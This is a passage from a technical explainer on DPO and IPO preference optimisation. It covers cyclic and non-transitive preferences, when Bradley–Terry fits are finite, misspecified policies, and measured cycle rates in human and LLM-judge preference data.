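p(B ≻ C) = ½ + [2μ(A) + 2μ(B) + μ(C)]/4.

A beats both B and C, but B's average win rate is higher than A's by μ(C)[μ(A) + μ(B)]/4. Under a uniform μ, 58 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 58 per cent prefer A to C, and 92 per cent prefer B to C. The average win rates are 0.556 for A, 0.611 for B and 0.333 for C. As in the earlier Elo example, B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. At β = 0.1, IPO makes B 1.7 times as likely as A, and DPO makes it about 11 times as likely.

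In Proposition 4, we fix μ first and then choose the preferences. Theorem 5 starts from the preferences and shows that, if they have a Condorcet winner, some μ puts that response first. If μ consisted entirely of the Condorcet winner, the winner would average one half against copies of itself, and every other response would average less. The winner still comes first if we mix in a small enough probability of every other response. A much smaller change to μ is often enough. In the example above, A comes first whenever C makes up less than 20 per cent of μ.

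A similar argument covers the Smith set. Some mixture of its members gives each member an average of at least one half, as the mixture of one sixth, one sixth and two thirds does in the uneven cycle. Every outsider loses to each member, so it averages less than one half. Again, giving the outsiders a small probability in the mixture doesn't change the result.

Choosing μ this way is difficult in practice because it requires information about the preferences that the comparisons are meant to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that people and well-trained models produce preferred responses more often than a uniform sampler would, which moves μ in a helpful direction. They suggest estimating the preferences first and then choosing μ, but leave the procedure to future work.

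Their Proposition 6 describes transitive preferences for which the best of K responses can rank anywhere except last, depending on μ. With four responses, suppose y1 beats each of the others with probability 0.51, while y2 beats y3 and y4, and y3 beats y4, each with probability 0.99. Then y1 ranks first if μ is concentrated on y2, second (behind y2) if it is concentrated on y3, and third if it is concentrated on y4.

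The same proposition shows that for some transitive preferences no μ gives the correct order. For example, suppose that the majorities among A, B, C and D are as follows:

| Pair | Preference probability |
|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 |
| A over C | 0.65 |
| A over D | 0.55 |
| B over C | 0.75 |
| B over D | 0.65 |
| C over D | 0.60 |

No μ produces the correct order, which is A, B, C, D. For A to rank at least as high as B, A and B together must make up at least two thirds of μ, but for C to rank at least as high as D, A and B together must make up at most half.

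These problems disappear under strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out majorities that shrink as responses get further apart in the order. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every possible opponent. Any weighted average keeps this order, so IPO never reverses two responses, whatever μ is. Chen and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 8, which covers all Bradley–Terry preferences and also the matrix with 0.60 for every pair, so preferences can depart from Bradley–Terry without affecting the ranking. Their ranking results are for IPO, but they also hold for DPO whenever its optimum is finite, because the two methods then order responses the same way.

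Even when μ can't change the order, it can change the size of IPO's reward gaps, as in the earlier example where a very poor response made up most of μ. Chen and colleagues prove that shifting μ towards higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two responses, under a condition on how the differences in win rate are spread across opponents. Under Bradley–Terry, for instance, the condition holds for sufficiently separated good responses if the good responses are a small group far above a long tail of poor ones. Sampling from a better model can therefore make IPO's policy more concentrated at the same β.

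### Is average win rate a good rule?

A response that beats every other by majority is called a Condorcet winner, and choosing a different one needs a justification. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), which studies how to find the best option from noisy pairwise comparisons, argues that there is good reason to insist on a Condorcet winner when one exists. It describes the option with the highest average win rate as the one that beats the others by the most, rather than the one that beats the most others. These two criteria often disagree. In the preference matrices the paper examines, the overlap between the option with the highest average win rate and the options that win the most majority contests was only 51 per cent.

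The argument for the average win rate is that counting majorities ignores their size. In the example where B overtakes A, replacing a random response to C with B would please far more raters than replacing it with A. If the aim is to produce responses that raters prefer to an existing model's, the average win rate against that model's responses measures success directly. Halpern and colleagues say the rule favours broad acceptability over narrow majorities, which tends to produce compromise responses and rank polarising ones lower.

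The average win rate also has two basic consistency properties. If every rater has a consistent ranking and all prefer y to y′, y has the higher average win rate, because each rater also prefers y to everything they rank below y′. Chen and colleagues prove that if more raters come to prefer y to y′ and nothing else changes, IPO never lowers the probability of y relative to y′. Both properties hold for any μ with full support.

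The dependence on μ is a more serious objection when μ reflects an accident of sampling. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. Suppose a model has one wording each for answers A and B in the uneven cycle and eight for answer C, and samples all ten equally often. If raters are indifferent between the wordings of C, this case matches the table row with weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so B replaces A at the top even though no rater's preferences among the answers have changed.

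Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from Procaccia and co-authors, who give less weight in the Bradley–Terry loss to responses that resemble many others. If the loss also penalizes large rewards, and preferences vary smoothly across responses, adding a near-duplicate has only a small effect on the fitted rewards. But the method needs a measure of similarity, and the result depends on which one developers choose.

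Another objection is that the average win rate ignores how strongly each rater feels. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader: one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium summaries, but medium summaries have the highest average win rate, by about a third of a percentage point. Medium summaries are also the Condorcet winner, with a majority of 50.3 per cent over each alternative. A rule based on majorities would therefore choose them too, so the example counts against anonymous pairwise votes as much as against averaging them.

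Halpern and colleagues report bounds on how much such votes can reduce average utility. They assume raters have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose according to Bradley–Terry, with a parameter η that sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. In the worst case, the best achievable average utility exceeds that of the response with the highest average win rate by a factor that grows at least linearly and at most quadratically with η. With one comparison per rater, no rule can guarantee a factor below about η/2 when η is large.

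Raters can also gain by voting dishonestly, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. A rater who ranks the responses A, B, C and is asked to compare B with C can vote for C. This lowers B's average win rate and makes A more likely to come first, even though A wasn't in the comparison.

Developers can change the voting rule without changing the loss. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several votes per pair and keep only the majority choice as the label. If every pair is equally common, Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. For IPO, this preprocessing puts a Condorcet winner c first under any μ with full support. Its average becomes 1 − μ(c)/2, since it wins every comparison except those with itself. Any other response y loses to c and averages at most 1 − μ(c) − μ(y)/2, which is lower. In the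 example where 58 per cent of raters prefer A to B, A would return to first place.

DPO moves towards the same winner but has no finite optimum, because the labels are one-sided. The preprocessing also treats a 51 per cent majority like a 99 per cent majority, and it cannot resolve a cycle. With this preprocessing, both methods would leave the policy at π_ref in the uneven cycle with a uniform μ, although nine in ten raters prefer A to B.

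## Small datasets and neural policies

DPO's loss has a minimum at finite rewards if every preference probability lies strictly between zero and one. But training uses recorded votes, and a few votes can easily all go the same way. Azar and colleagues give the example of a preference that 80 per cent of raters share. Three randomly drawn raters will all vote the same way 52 per cent of the time, and ten will do so 11 per cent of the time. The data then make the preference look certain, and DPO may have no finite optimum. IPO always has a finite optimum because its loss is quadratic in the reward gaps.

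### When DPO's rewards are finite

In 1957, L. R. Ford published the exact condition for a Bradley–Terry fit to be finite. However we split the responses into two groups, each group must have at least one recorded win over the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit Zermelo as well as Ford, and give an equivalent condition that a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other, where each response in the chain has beaten the next at least once. DPO minimises the same loss, so the condition also applies to its implicit rewards, as long as the policy can take any form.

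To see why the condition is necessary, suppose one group won every comparison with the other. Raising every reward in the winning group by the same amount doesn't change the loss on comparisons within either group, but it lowers the loss on every comparison between them. A larger increase lowers the loss further, so no finite rewards are optimal.

The condition is also sufficient because of these chains. If the rewards grew without limit, some response y would be arbitrarily far above another response y′. But there is a chain of wins from y′ to y, so somewhere along it a loser's reward would exceed the winner's by an arbitrarily large amount, and the loss on that comparison would also grow without limit.

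If a chain of wins leads from one response to another and a second chain leads back, the two chains form a loop. DPO therefore has a finite optimum only if the recorded votes contain loops, which is nearly the opposite of needing transitive data. The shortest loop occurs when two raters disagree about a pair of responses. Because these loops consist of individual votes, the majority preferences need not form a cycle.

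When the condition fails, some reward gaps may still be finite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows how to sort pairs of responses into three cases. If chains of wins run both ways between two responses, the fitted preference probability lies strictly between zero and one. If a chain runs only from y to y′, the fitted probability that y wins is one. If no chain runs in either direction, the data don't determine the probability.

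Bong and Rinaldo also estimate, before any votes are collected, how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose raters compare every pair of 100 responses once, their choices follow Bradley–Terry, and no preference is stronger than 89 per cent. Bong and Rinaldo's Theorem 3.2 then implies at least an 80 per cent chance of a finite fit. The theorem is uninformative for very small sets, because its bound on the chance of failure is 2/√d for d responses, which is at least one when d is four or less.

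### Three votes on three responses

If raters compare each pair of three responses once, there are eight possible outcomes, of which six are complete orders and two are cycles. Only the cycles satisfy Ford's condition. If the true Bradley–Terry rewards are 1, 0 and −1, a cycle occurs 13 per cent of the time. The other 87 per cent of the time, DPO's fitted rewards are infinite even though the true ones are small.

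Azar and colleagues ran an experiment on D1, one of the complete orders, in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. They gave each response its own adjustable logit, so the policy could take any form. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, on batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement from these three, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. For every β they tried, DPO converged to always giving A. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

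Under DPO, β affects only how far the rewards must move before the policy becomes nearly deterministic. With a uniform reference, A is 99 times as likely as B once its implicit reward leads by 4.6β. That lead is 0.46 at β = 0.1, where DPO predicts that only 61 per cent of raters prefer A to B, and 4.6 at β = 1, where it predicts 99 per cent. Since every vote went to A, training keeps increasing the lead beyond these values.

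IPO's rewards for D1 are ⅓ for A, 0 for B and −⅓ for C. They are a compromise, since the reward differences for the three pairs can't all equal their target of one half. With a uniform reference policy, A's probability is 0.96 at β = 0.1 and 0.45 at β = 1.

The paper also names the cycle D2, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the experiment did not include it. As in the symmetric cycle, the exact optimum for both methods is π_ref, although the experiment's random batches would make the policy fluctuate around it.

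A single extra vote can make DPO's rewards finite. Suppose we add one vote for C over A to D1. The votes now contain the loop A, B, C, A, which passes through every response. By symmetry the rewards are a, 0 and −a. A has won two of its three comparisons, one with B and two with C, so

σ(a) + 2σ(2a) = 2,

which gives a = 0.42. If the extra vote is for C over B instead, B and C are level but A remains unbeaten, and DPO still moves towards always giving A.

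The table compares the four datasets, with B's reward set to zero. The last two columns give A's probability at β = 1 with a uniform reference.

| Votes | DPO rewards of A, B, C | IPO rewards of A, B, C | π(A), DPO | π(A), IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 (order) | +∞, 0, −∞ | 0.33, 0, −0.33 | 1 | 0.45 |
| D2 (cycle) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| D1 and C over A | 0.42, 0, −0.42 | 0.10, 0, −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
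| D1 and C over B | +∞, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.45 |

A reward model trained separately on D1 has no finite optimum either, but Azar and colleagues expect RLHF to be more robust than DPO in practice because developers regularise the reward network, which DPO doesn't have. Regularisation keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage works as intended.

Developers who stop DPO early need a way to tell when to stop. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, argue that the loss on held-out comparisons is an unreliable signal because it is only loosely related to the quality of what the model writes. Their alternative, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and scores each response by whichever policy is least favourable to it. Their analysis also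 limits each policy's implicit reward gaps to twice the largest possible true reward, so one-sided votes can push a gap only as far as that limit.

PEPO also adds a positive margin to the gap inside the logistic function. The margin makes each policy more conservative, but the margin alone would not keep the rewards finite, since the loss on a one-sided pair would still fall as the gap grew. The method improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Its guarantees require that raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they don't cover cyclic preferences.

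### One pair per prompt

Most preference datasets are sparser than D1. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, each prompt typically comes with two responses, and the vast majority of datasets either have a single rater or publish only the combined label. Such a prompt has only one recorded win, which can't satisfy Ford's condition.

If the policy could vary freely from one prompt to the next, DPO would push the loser's probability towards zero relative to the winner's on every prompt. IPO would make every winner's implicit reward one half higher than the loser's. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the winner against the loser by exp(5), or about 148. Both methods would treat a preference shared by 51 per cent of raters the same as one shared by 99 per cent, because the label is the same.

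A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so its responses to different prompts can't vary freely. If it treats 100 similar pairs alike, and the response with some feature wins 75 of them, DPO and IPO each fit the reward gap they would fit if 100 raters had judged one pair and split 75 to 25. Sharing parameters thus lets single votes from different prompts act together as a preference probability, but it also lets those votes conflict.

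Butler and Whelan use a result from logistic regression that extends Ford's condition to such cases. If the reward gaps are linear in the parameters, a finite fit exists unless some change to the parameters would increase the winner's lead in at least one comparison without reducing it in any other. With a large network, such a change is often possible across all the training data. With a small one, increasing the lead in some comparisons may require reducing it in others, which keeps the rewards finite.

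Suppose three prompts each have one labelled pair. The rater prefers a formal answer to a chatty one for a complaint to a bank, a chatty answer to a terse one for advice to a friend, and a terse answer to a formal one for a kitchen reminder. If the network can only learn one number for each style, these labels are equivalent to D2, and both methods leave the styles at their reference probabilities. If the network can distinguish the prompts, it can fit all three labels, because it can score a formal answer higher for the bank complaint than for the kitchen reminder.

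We can't tell from the labels whether the raters' preferences are cyclic. Raters who prefer formal to chatty, chatty to terse and terse to formal on every prompt could have produced these labels, and so could raters with a consistent order on each prompt. Any dataset with one label per prompt is compatible with transitive preferences, and even with Bradley–Terry, because we can always give each prompt's winner the higher reward.

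The training loss can't show whether preferences within a prompt form a cycle either. Fitting every label shows only that the network can distinguish the prompts. If the loss stays high, the raters may disagree, the network may be too limited, training may have stopped early, or preferences may differ between prompts in a way the network has missed. To find a cycle within a prompt, researchers need at least three responses to it, with votes comparing each response to the next in the possible cycle.

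Existing statistical theory is of limited use for such sparse data. Sun and colleagues cite a procedure for ranking N competitors that needs on the order of N log³N comparisons. A dataset with one pair per prompt has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, so learning from it depends on the network generalizing across prompts. They also note that existing theory on classification with deep networks doesn't apply directly, because it allows an arbitrary function of the two inputs, whereas a reward model must score both responses with the same network and subtract one score from the other.

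### When the network can't represent the right rewards

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* analyses how DPO can go wrong with a limited network, even when raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly and the votes are unlimited. A network with fixed architecture can produce only some policies, and therefore only some implicit rewards. If the true rewards are not among them, DPO chooses the available rewards whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true probabilities. The paper measures closeness by the KL divergence for each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. Proposition 1 calls the chosen reward a projection of the true reward.

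In the paper's example, three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and the trained policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to exp(−θ) for A, exp(θ) for B and 1 for C. The implicit rewards relative to C are −βθ for A, βθ for B and 0 for C. A and B can't both be above 0, so no value of θ gives the correct order.

Now suppose that 80 per cent of the comparisons are between B and C, and each of the other two pairs has 10 per cent. Raters prefer B to C with probability 0.73, so most of the data push B above C. The same change pushes A below C. DPO settles at βθ = 0.31, with these results at β = 1:

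| Response | True reward | Implicit reward | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −0.31 | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| B | 2 | 0.31 | 0.333 | 0.442 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.323 |

The best response has become the least likely, and the average true reward has fallen from 2 to 1.91. Two-stage RLHF with the true reward could not lower the average, even with the same one-parameter policy. The KL penalty is zero at the start of training, so any policy that improves the objective must also have a higher average reward. DPO and RLHF no longer share an optimum here because the argument for their equivalence assumes that the policy can take any form, and a one-parameter policy is too restricted.

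The outcome depends on how often the raters compared each pair. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO puts A first, with a reward of 0.43, but B falls to −0.43, below C. A drops below B once comparisons of B with C are about 3.65 times as common as those of either other pair. The paper proves its result for large β, using a linear approximation to the implicit rewards. In this example the reward gaps are exactly linear in θ, so the reversal occurs at any β. IPO can also rank A below B. With the 80–10–10 split, it gives A a reward of −0.08 and B 0.08.

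This failure can resemble the effect of a cycle, since in both cases the policy contradicts some majorities and the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. But the true log-odds here sum to zero around the loop, and a policy with one more free parameter would fit them perfectly. A larger network still couldn't fit a cycle, because it would assign only one number to each response.

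The weighted residuals also differ. With a cycle, they sum to zero at every response, but in the one-parameter example they sum to 0.084 for A, 0.084 for B and −0.168 for C. These nonzero sums mean that other rewards would fit the votes better, but the policy can't produce them. Checking the sums requires several comparisons per response, so it can't be done with one pair per prompt.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each response to the implicit reward during training. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty keeps them from accounting for the rest. This corrects for a limited network, but AuxDPO still assigns each response a single total reward, so it can't represent a cycle of preferences.

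The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated model answers, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. They measured accuracy as how often the model gave the chosen response higher logits. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 14 per cent over the original model with DPO and by 32 per cent with AuxDPO. For Qwen3-0.6B, it fell by 8 per cent with DPO and rose by 18 per cent with AuxDPO. One would expect these results if limited networks were making DPO less effective. They don't show how much of the gain comes from fixing that problem, because the numbers AuxDPO adds also change how each label affects training.

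### How well implicit rewards rank new pairs

A trained policy can rank two responses by their probabilities or by their implicit rewards, and the two rankings can differ. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* used probabilities and found that most tuned models ranked under 60 per cent of pairs correctly. Those figures partly reflect the reference policy, so they don't measure the accuracy of the implicit reward.

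Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same UltraFeedback comparisons and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit models computed the reward with a linear layer applied to the network's internal representation of the response. The implicit models were usually less accurate on new pairs from UltraFeedback. They also did worse than the explicit models when the researchers paraphrased the responses or translated them into another language. On mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data, the implicit models did about as well as the explicit models or better.

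Cyclic preferences can't explain the gap between explicit and implicit reward models, because both give each response one number. Razin and colleagues trace the gap to how training on one response affects the rewards of others. An explicit reward depends mainly on the model's internal representation of the response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends more on the specific tokens, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. An implicit reward model may therefore combine votes from different prompts based more on shared wording than on shared meaning.

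They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start, which is easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B, a small open model, never generated a correct route, but it ranked 99.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit model. This is possible because an implicit reward depends on the ratio of π to π_ref, so a correct answer can get a large reward while remaining extremely unlikely.

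*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a harder test, a benchmark of 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles. For each response, language models wrote a prompt for which that response is the most suitable of the four. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, ranked the suitable response higher in 55.4 per cent of pairs. An explicit Tulu 3 reward model of the same size scored 62.7 per cent, and the best of the 24 models tested scored 70.0 per cent. The implicit reward ranked the suitable response above all three others 31.1 per cent of the time, and the explicit Tulu 3 model did so 39.3 per cent of the time. This comparison is less controlled than that of Razin and colleagues, who used the same training data for both kinds of model.

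The benchmark presents every pair of responses under two opposite prompts, one suited to each response, so a reward that didn't depend on the prompt would get exactly half the pairs right, barring ties, and would pick the best of four exactly a quarter of the time. Tulu 3's implicit reward scores only slightly above both figures, so it makes little use of the stylistic requirements in the prompt. A reward with this weakness could make consistent preferences on different prompts appear to conflict, as in the example of the bank, the friend and the kitchen.

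## How common cycles are in preference data

Majority preferences in a dataset can form a cycle because raters disagree with one another, individual raters judge different pairs by different criteria, labels contain random errors, or the way responses are presented, such as their order, affects the labels. More votes on the same pairs remove cycles caused by random error but not those caused by disagreement or shifting criteria.

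The table shows how likely the recorded majorities on three responses are to form a cycle when each vote comes from a newly drawn rater. The first group of raters follows Bradley–Terry, with 60 per cent preferring A to B, 60 per cent B to C and 69.2 per cent A to C. The second group splits evenly on every pair. In the third group, the true majorities form a cycle, and each majority is two thirds.

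| Votes per pair | Bradley–Terry raters | Evenly split raters | Cyclic majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 25% | 33% |
| 11 | 10% | 25% | 68% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 25% | 99.9% |

With one vote per pair, the three groups are hard to tell apart. More votes eliminate the accidental cycles in the first group and confirm the real ones in the third. In the second group, where responses are nearly equal in quality, cycles persist until the number of votes is very large.

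### Noise and presentation

Individual judgements are noisy enough to produce many accidental cycles. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat judgements on the same pairs of responses after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If all pairs were equally noisy, each answer would match the person's usual preference 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A person with a consistent underlying order would then produce a cycle in 16 per cent of triples. The true figure is probably lower, because people make fewer mistakes when one response is much better. Agreement was 74 per cent when the person had first called one response "much" better, and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly" better.

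Some human inconsistency is systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many raters have no settled opinion and construct one from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency tended in particular directions, and that dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. More votes from similar raters would not correct such errors. But these figures concern ratings of harm and do not measure how often preferences cycle.

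If developers always show a pair of responses in the same order, collecting more votes repeats any order bias. If they show each order equally often and the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever response comes first, averaging the votes preserves the majority preference but makes it look weaker. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) measured order effects in JEV, a model used for pairwise judgements in political science. Swapping the two statements changed the winner in 37 per cent of JEV's least confident judgements, 11 per cent of those with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and almost none above 0.85. Order effects therefore tend to create cycles among nearly tied options, as noise does.

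### Whether individuals have cyclic preferences

Psychologists have long disputed whether one person's preferences can form a cycle for reasons other than chance. In experiments Amos Tversky published in 1969, people chose repeatedly between pairs of gambles from a series in which each gamble offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some participants usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance when comparing the first and last, so their preferences formed a cycle. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, so his results don't show how common it is.

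Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and concluded that chance could explain most of the violations of transitivity. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reported that their own participants' choices mostly fitted a model in which a person always has a transitive ranking, but the ranking varies from moment to moment. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* cites Tversky for the cyclic patterns "often present in heterogeneous human feedback", but his experiments tested individuals and provide little evidence about disagreement within a group.

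The account with varying rankings has a consequence that anyone can check. No ranking can agree with all three steps of a cycle, so if every vote reflects some ranking,

p(A ≻ B) + p(B ≻ C) + p(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

The three-rater cycle reaches this limit exactly. The uneven cycle in the earlier examples, with majorities of 90, 60 and 60 per cent, adds up to 2.1, so at least a tenth of its raters must have cyclic preferences themselves. In the four-response matrix that Azar and colleagues used to test IPO, the cycle adds up to 2.49, so at least 49 per cent of raters must have cyclic preferences.

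### Rates among language-model judges

Most measurements concern language models acting as judges, which developers use to compare models and to label training data. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and existing responses from 20 models. For each pair of responses, they averaged the judge's preference probability over both presentation orders, calling the judge twice per order.

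The hard measure is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models' responses violate transitivity. All violations count equally, regardless of size. If the judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, a 0.49 probability that A beats C counts the same as a probability of zero.

The soft measure uses Bradley–Terry to predict each pair's win probability from the other two pairs, then averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two are equal. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 per cent of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but the observed figure was 72 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this mismatch soft non-transitivity. In the terms used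 here, the preferences are transitive but not additive, so a high score on the soft measure does not show that there are cycles.

Three other studies report rates for judges of individual responses:

- Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on long answers to questions, taking the majority of three calls for each comparison.
- Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback and varied the order of the responses.
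- *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on summaries of 30 documents, with eight summaries of each.

| Study | Judge | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |
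| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10.8% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | four models | 0.8–4.1% |

A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, and GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to that rate. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, the order of the responses changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons, so its cycles are due more to its weakness as a judge than to the responses. The rates describe only the models tested, most of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

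The rates are not strictly comparable. Tripathi and colleagues count a violation whenever the judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. Their judges could declare ties, so some violations may be ties between A and C rather than cycles. Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable if B beats both A and C, since no cycle is then possible. They don't report the number of triples or whether their rates exclude the untestable ones. Excluding them would raise the rate for a judge that chooses at random from 25 to at least 33 per cent.

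GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when the three models were of similar quality, at 8.5 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent when each model was clearly better than the next. Cycles were more frequent when the order of presentation had a strong effect, but some remained on instructions where swapping the order never changed a preference. Xu and colleagues attribute these remaining cycles to the judge's reasoning, which may weigh different qualities in different comparisons. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging both orders produced 17 to 44 per cent fewer violations than choosing an order at random. Asking judges to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more violations.

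When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models. Cycles on single instructions can point in different directions and cancel out in the average. A leaderboard without cycles is therefore only weak evidence that preferences on individual prompts have none, and DPO and IPO train on preferences on individual prompts.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* also found that violations are concentrated in certain documents, although average rates are low, and argues that this is not random noise. But random noise would also concentrate violations in certain documents if those documents had several summaries of nearly equal quality. Telling the two explanations apart requires repeated judgements on the same summaries.

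### A much higher figure that counts something else

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports non-transitivity of 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-Max, measured as the share of responses that belong to at least one cycle, not the share of triples that form one. The researchers compared seven responses to each question and treated a pair as tied if the judge's choice changed with the order in which the two were shown. A tie counts as a link in both directions, so if A beats B, B beats C, and A and C tie, all three responses are in a cycle.

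A single inconsistent preference can greatly increase this measure. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. Only five of the 35 triples (14 per cent) are cyclic, but all seven responses belong to a cycle, so the measure is 100 per cent.

Yu and colleagues then removed the labels that caused cycles, about a fifth of the data, and fine-tuned a smaller judge on the rest. Making this judge more consistent evidently did little to make it more accurate. Its non-transitivity fell from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent, while its agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent.

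*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most of the cycles were noise. That is plausible, but the improvement doesn't prove it, because a method that can only learn a ranking may also benefit from removing a genuine cycle, especially if the benchmark also uses a ranking to score models.

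### What human-labelled datasets can show

None of these studies gives a cycle rate for human raters. Much of LFQA-HP-1M, a dataset of 1.3 million human preferences on 300,000 questions, can't be used to estimate one because it comes from SHP-2, a collection of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In SHP-2, a comment is labelled as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite appearing later. Each comment has one score, so these labels cannot form a cycle, even if the readers' preferences did.

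The preference pairs for a prompt cannot form a cycle if they come from numerical ratings or a single ranking, or if there is only one pair. Rankings can still hide inconsistency, because a judge's preference between two responses can depend on which other responses are ranked with them. When Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to rank three responses and then replaced one of them, the order of the other two reversed in 10.5 per cent of cases if the replaced response came last in the prompt, and in 17 per cent if it came first.

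*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes where cycles occur in a large preference dataset labelled jointly by people and language models. About three quarters of the pairs were objective and uncontroversial, and cycles and conflicting labels clustered in the rest. The paper gives no cycle rate. Its procedure corrects or down-weights labels that create cycles and contradict a reward model trained on human-verified data. Since that reward model follows Bradley–Terry, the procedure could also discard cycles that reflect raters' actual preferences.

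Researchers sometimes build cyclic datasets on purpose, and these don't show how common cycles are. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built four from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It selected triples of responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes between pairs. For example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. The datasets have 216 to 363 instances each and were used to test whether a preference model can represent cycles.

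### A theorem on the probability of cycles

Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume at least three raters, each with a strict ranking of all n responses, drawn independently. In one version of the theorem, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, rankings follow the Plackett–Luce formula, with a positive weight λ for each response in place of exp(r). If the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

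1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n.

The probability that at least one cycle exists can approach one while the share of cyclic triples stays small. With three raters and equally likely rankings, any three responses form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6 per cent. This share is the same for any number of responses, but ten responses contain 120 triples, so nearly seven of them will be cyclic on average. How badly DPO and IPO fit the data depends on the number and strength of the cycles, and the theorem does not cover their strength.

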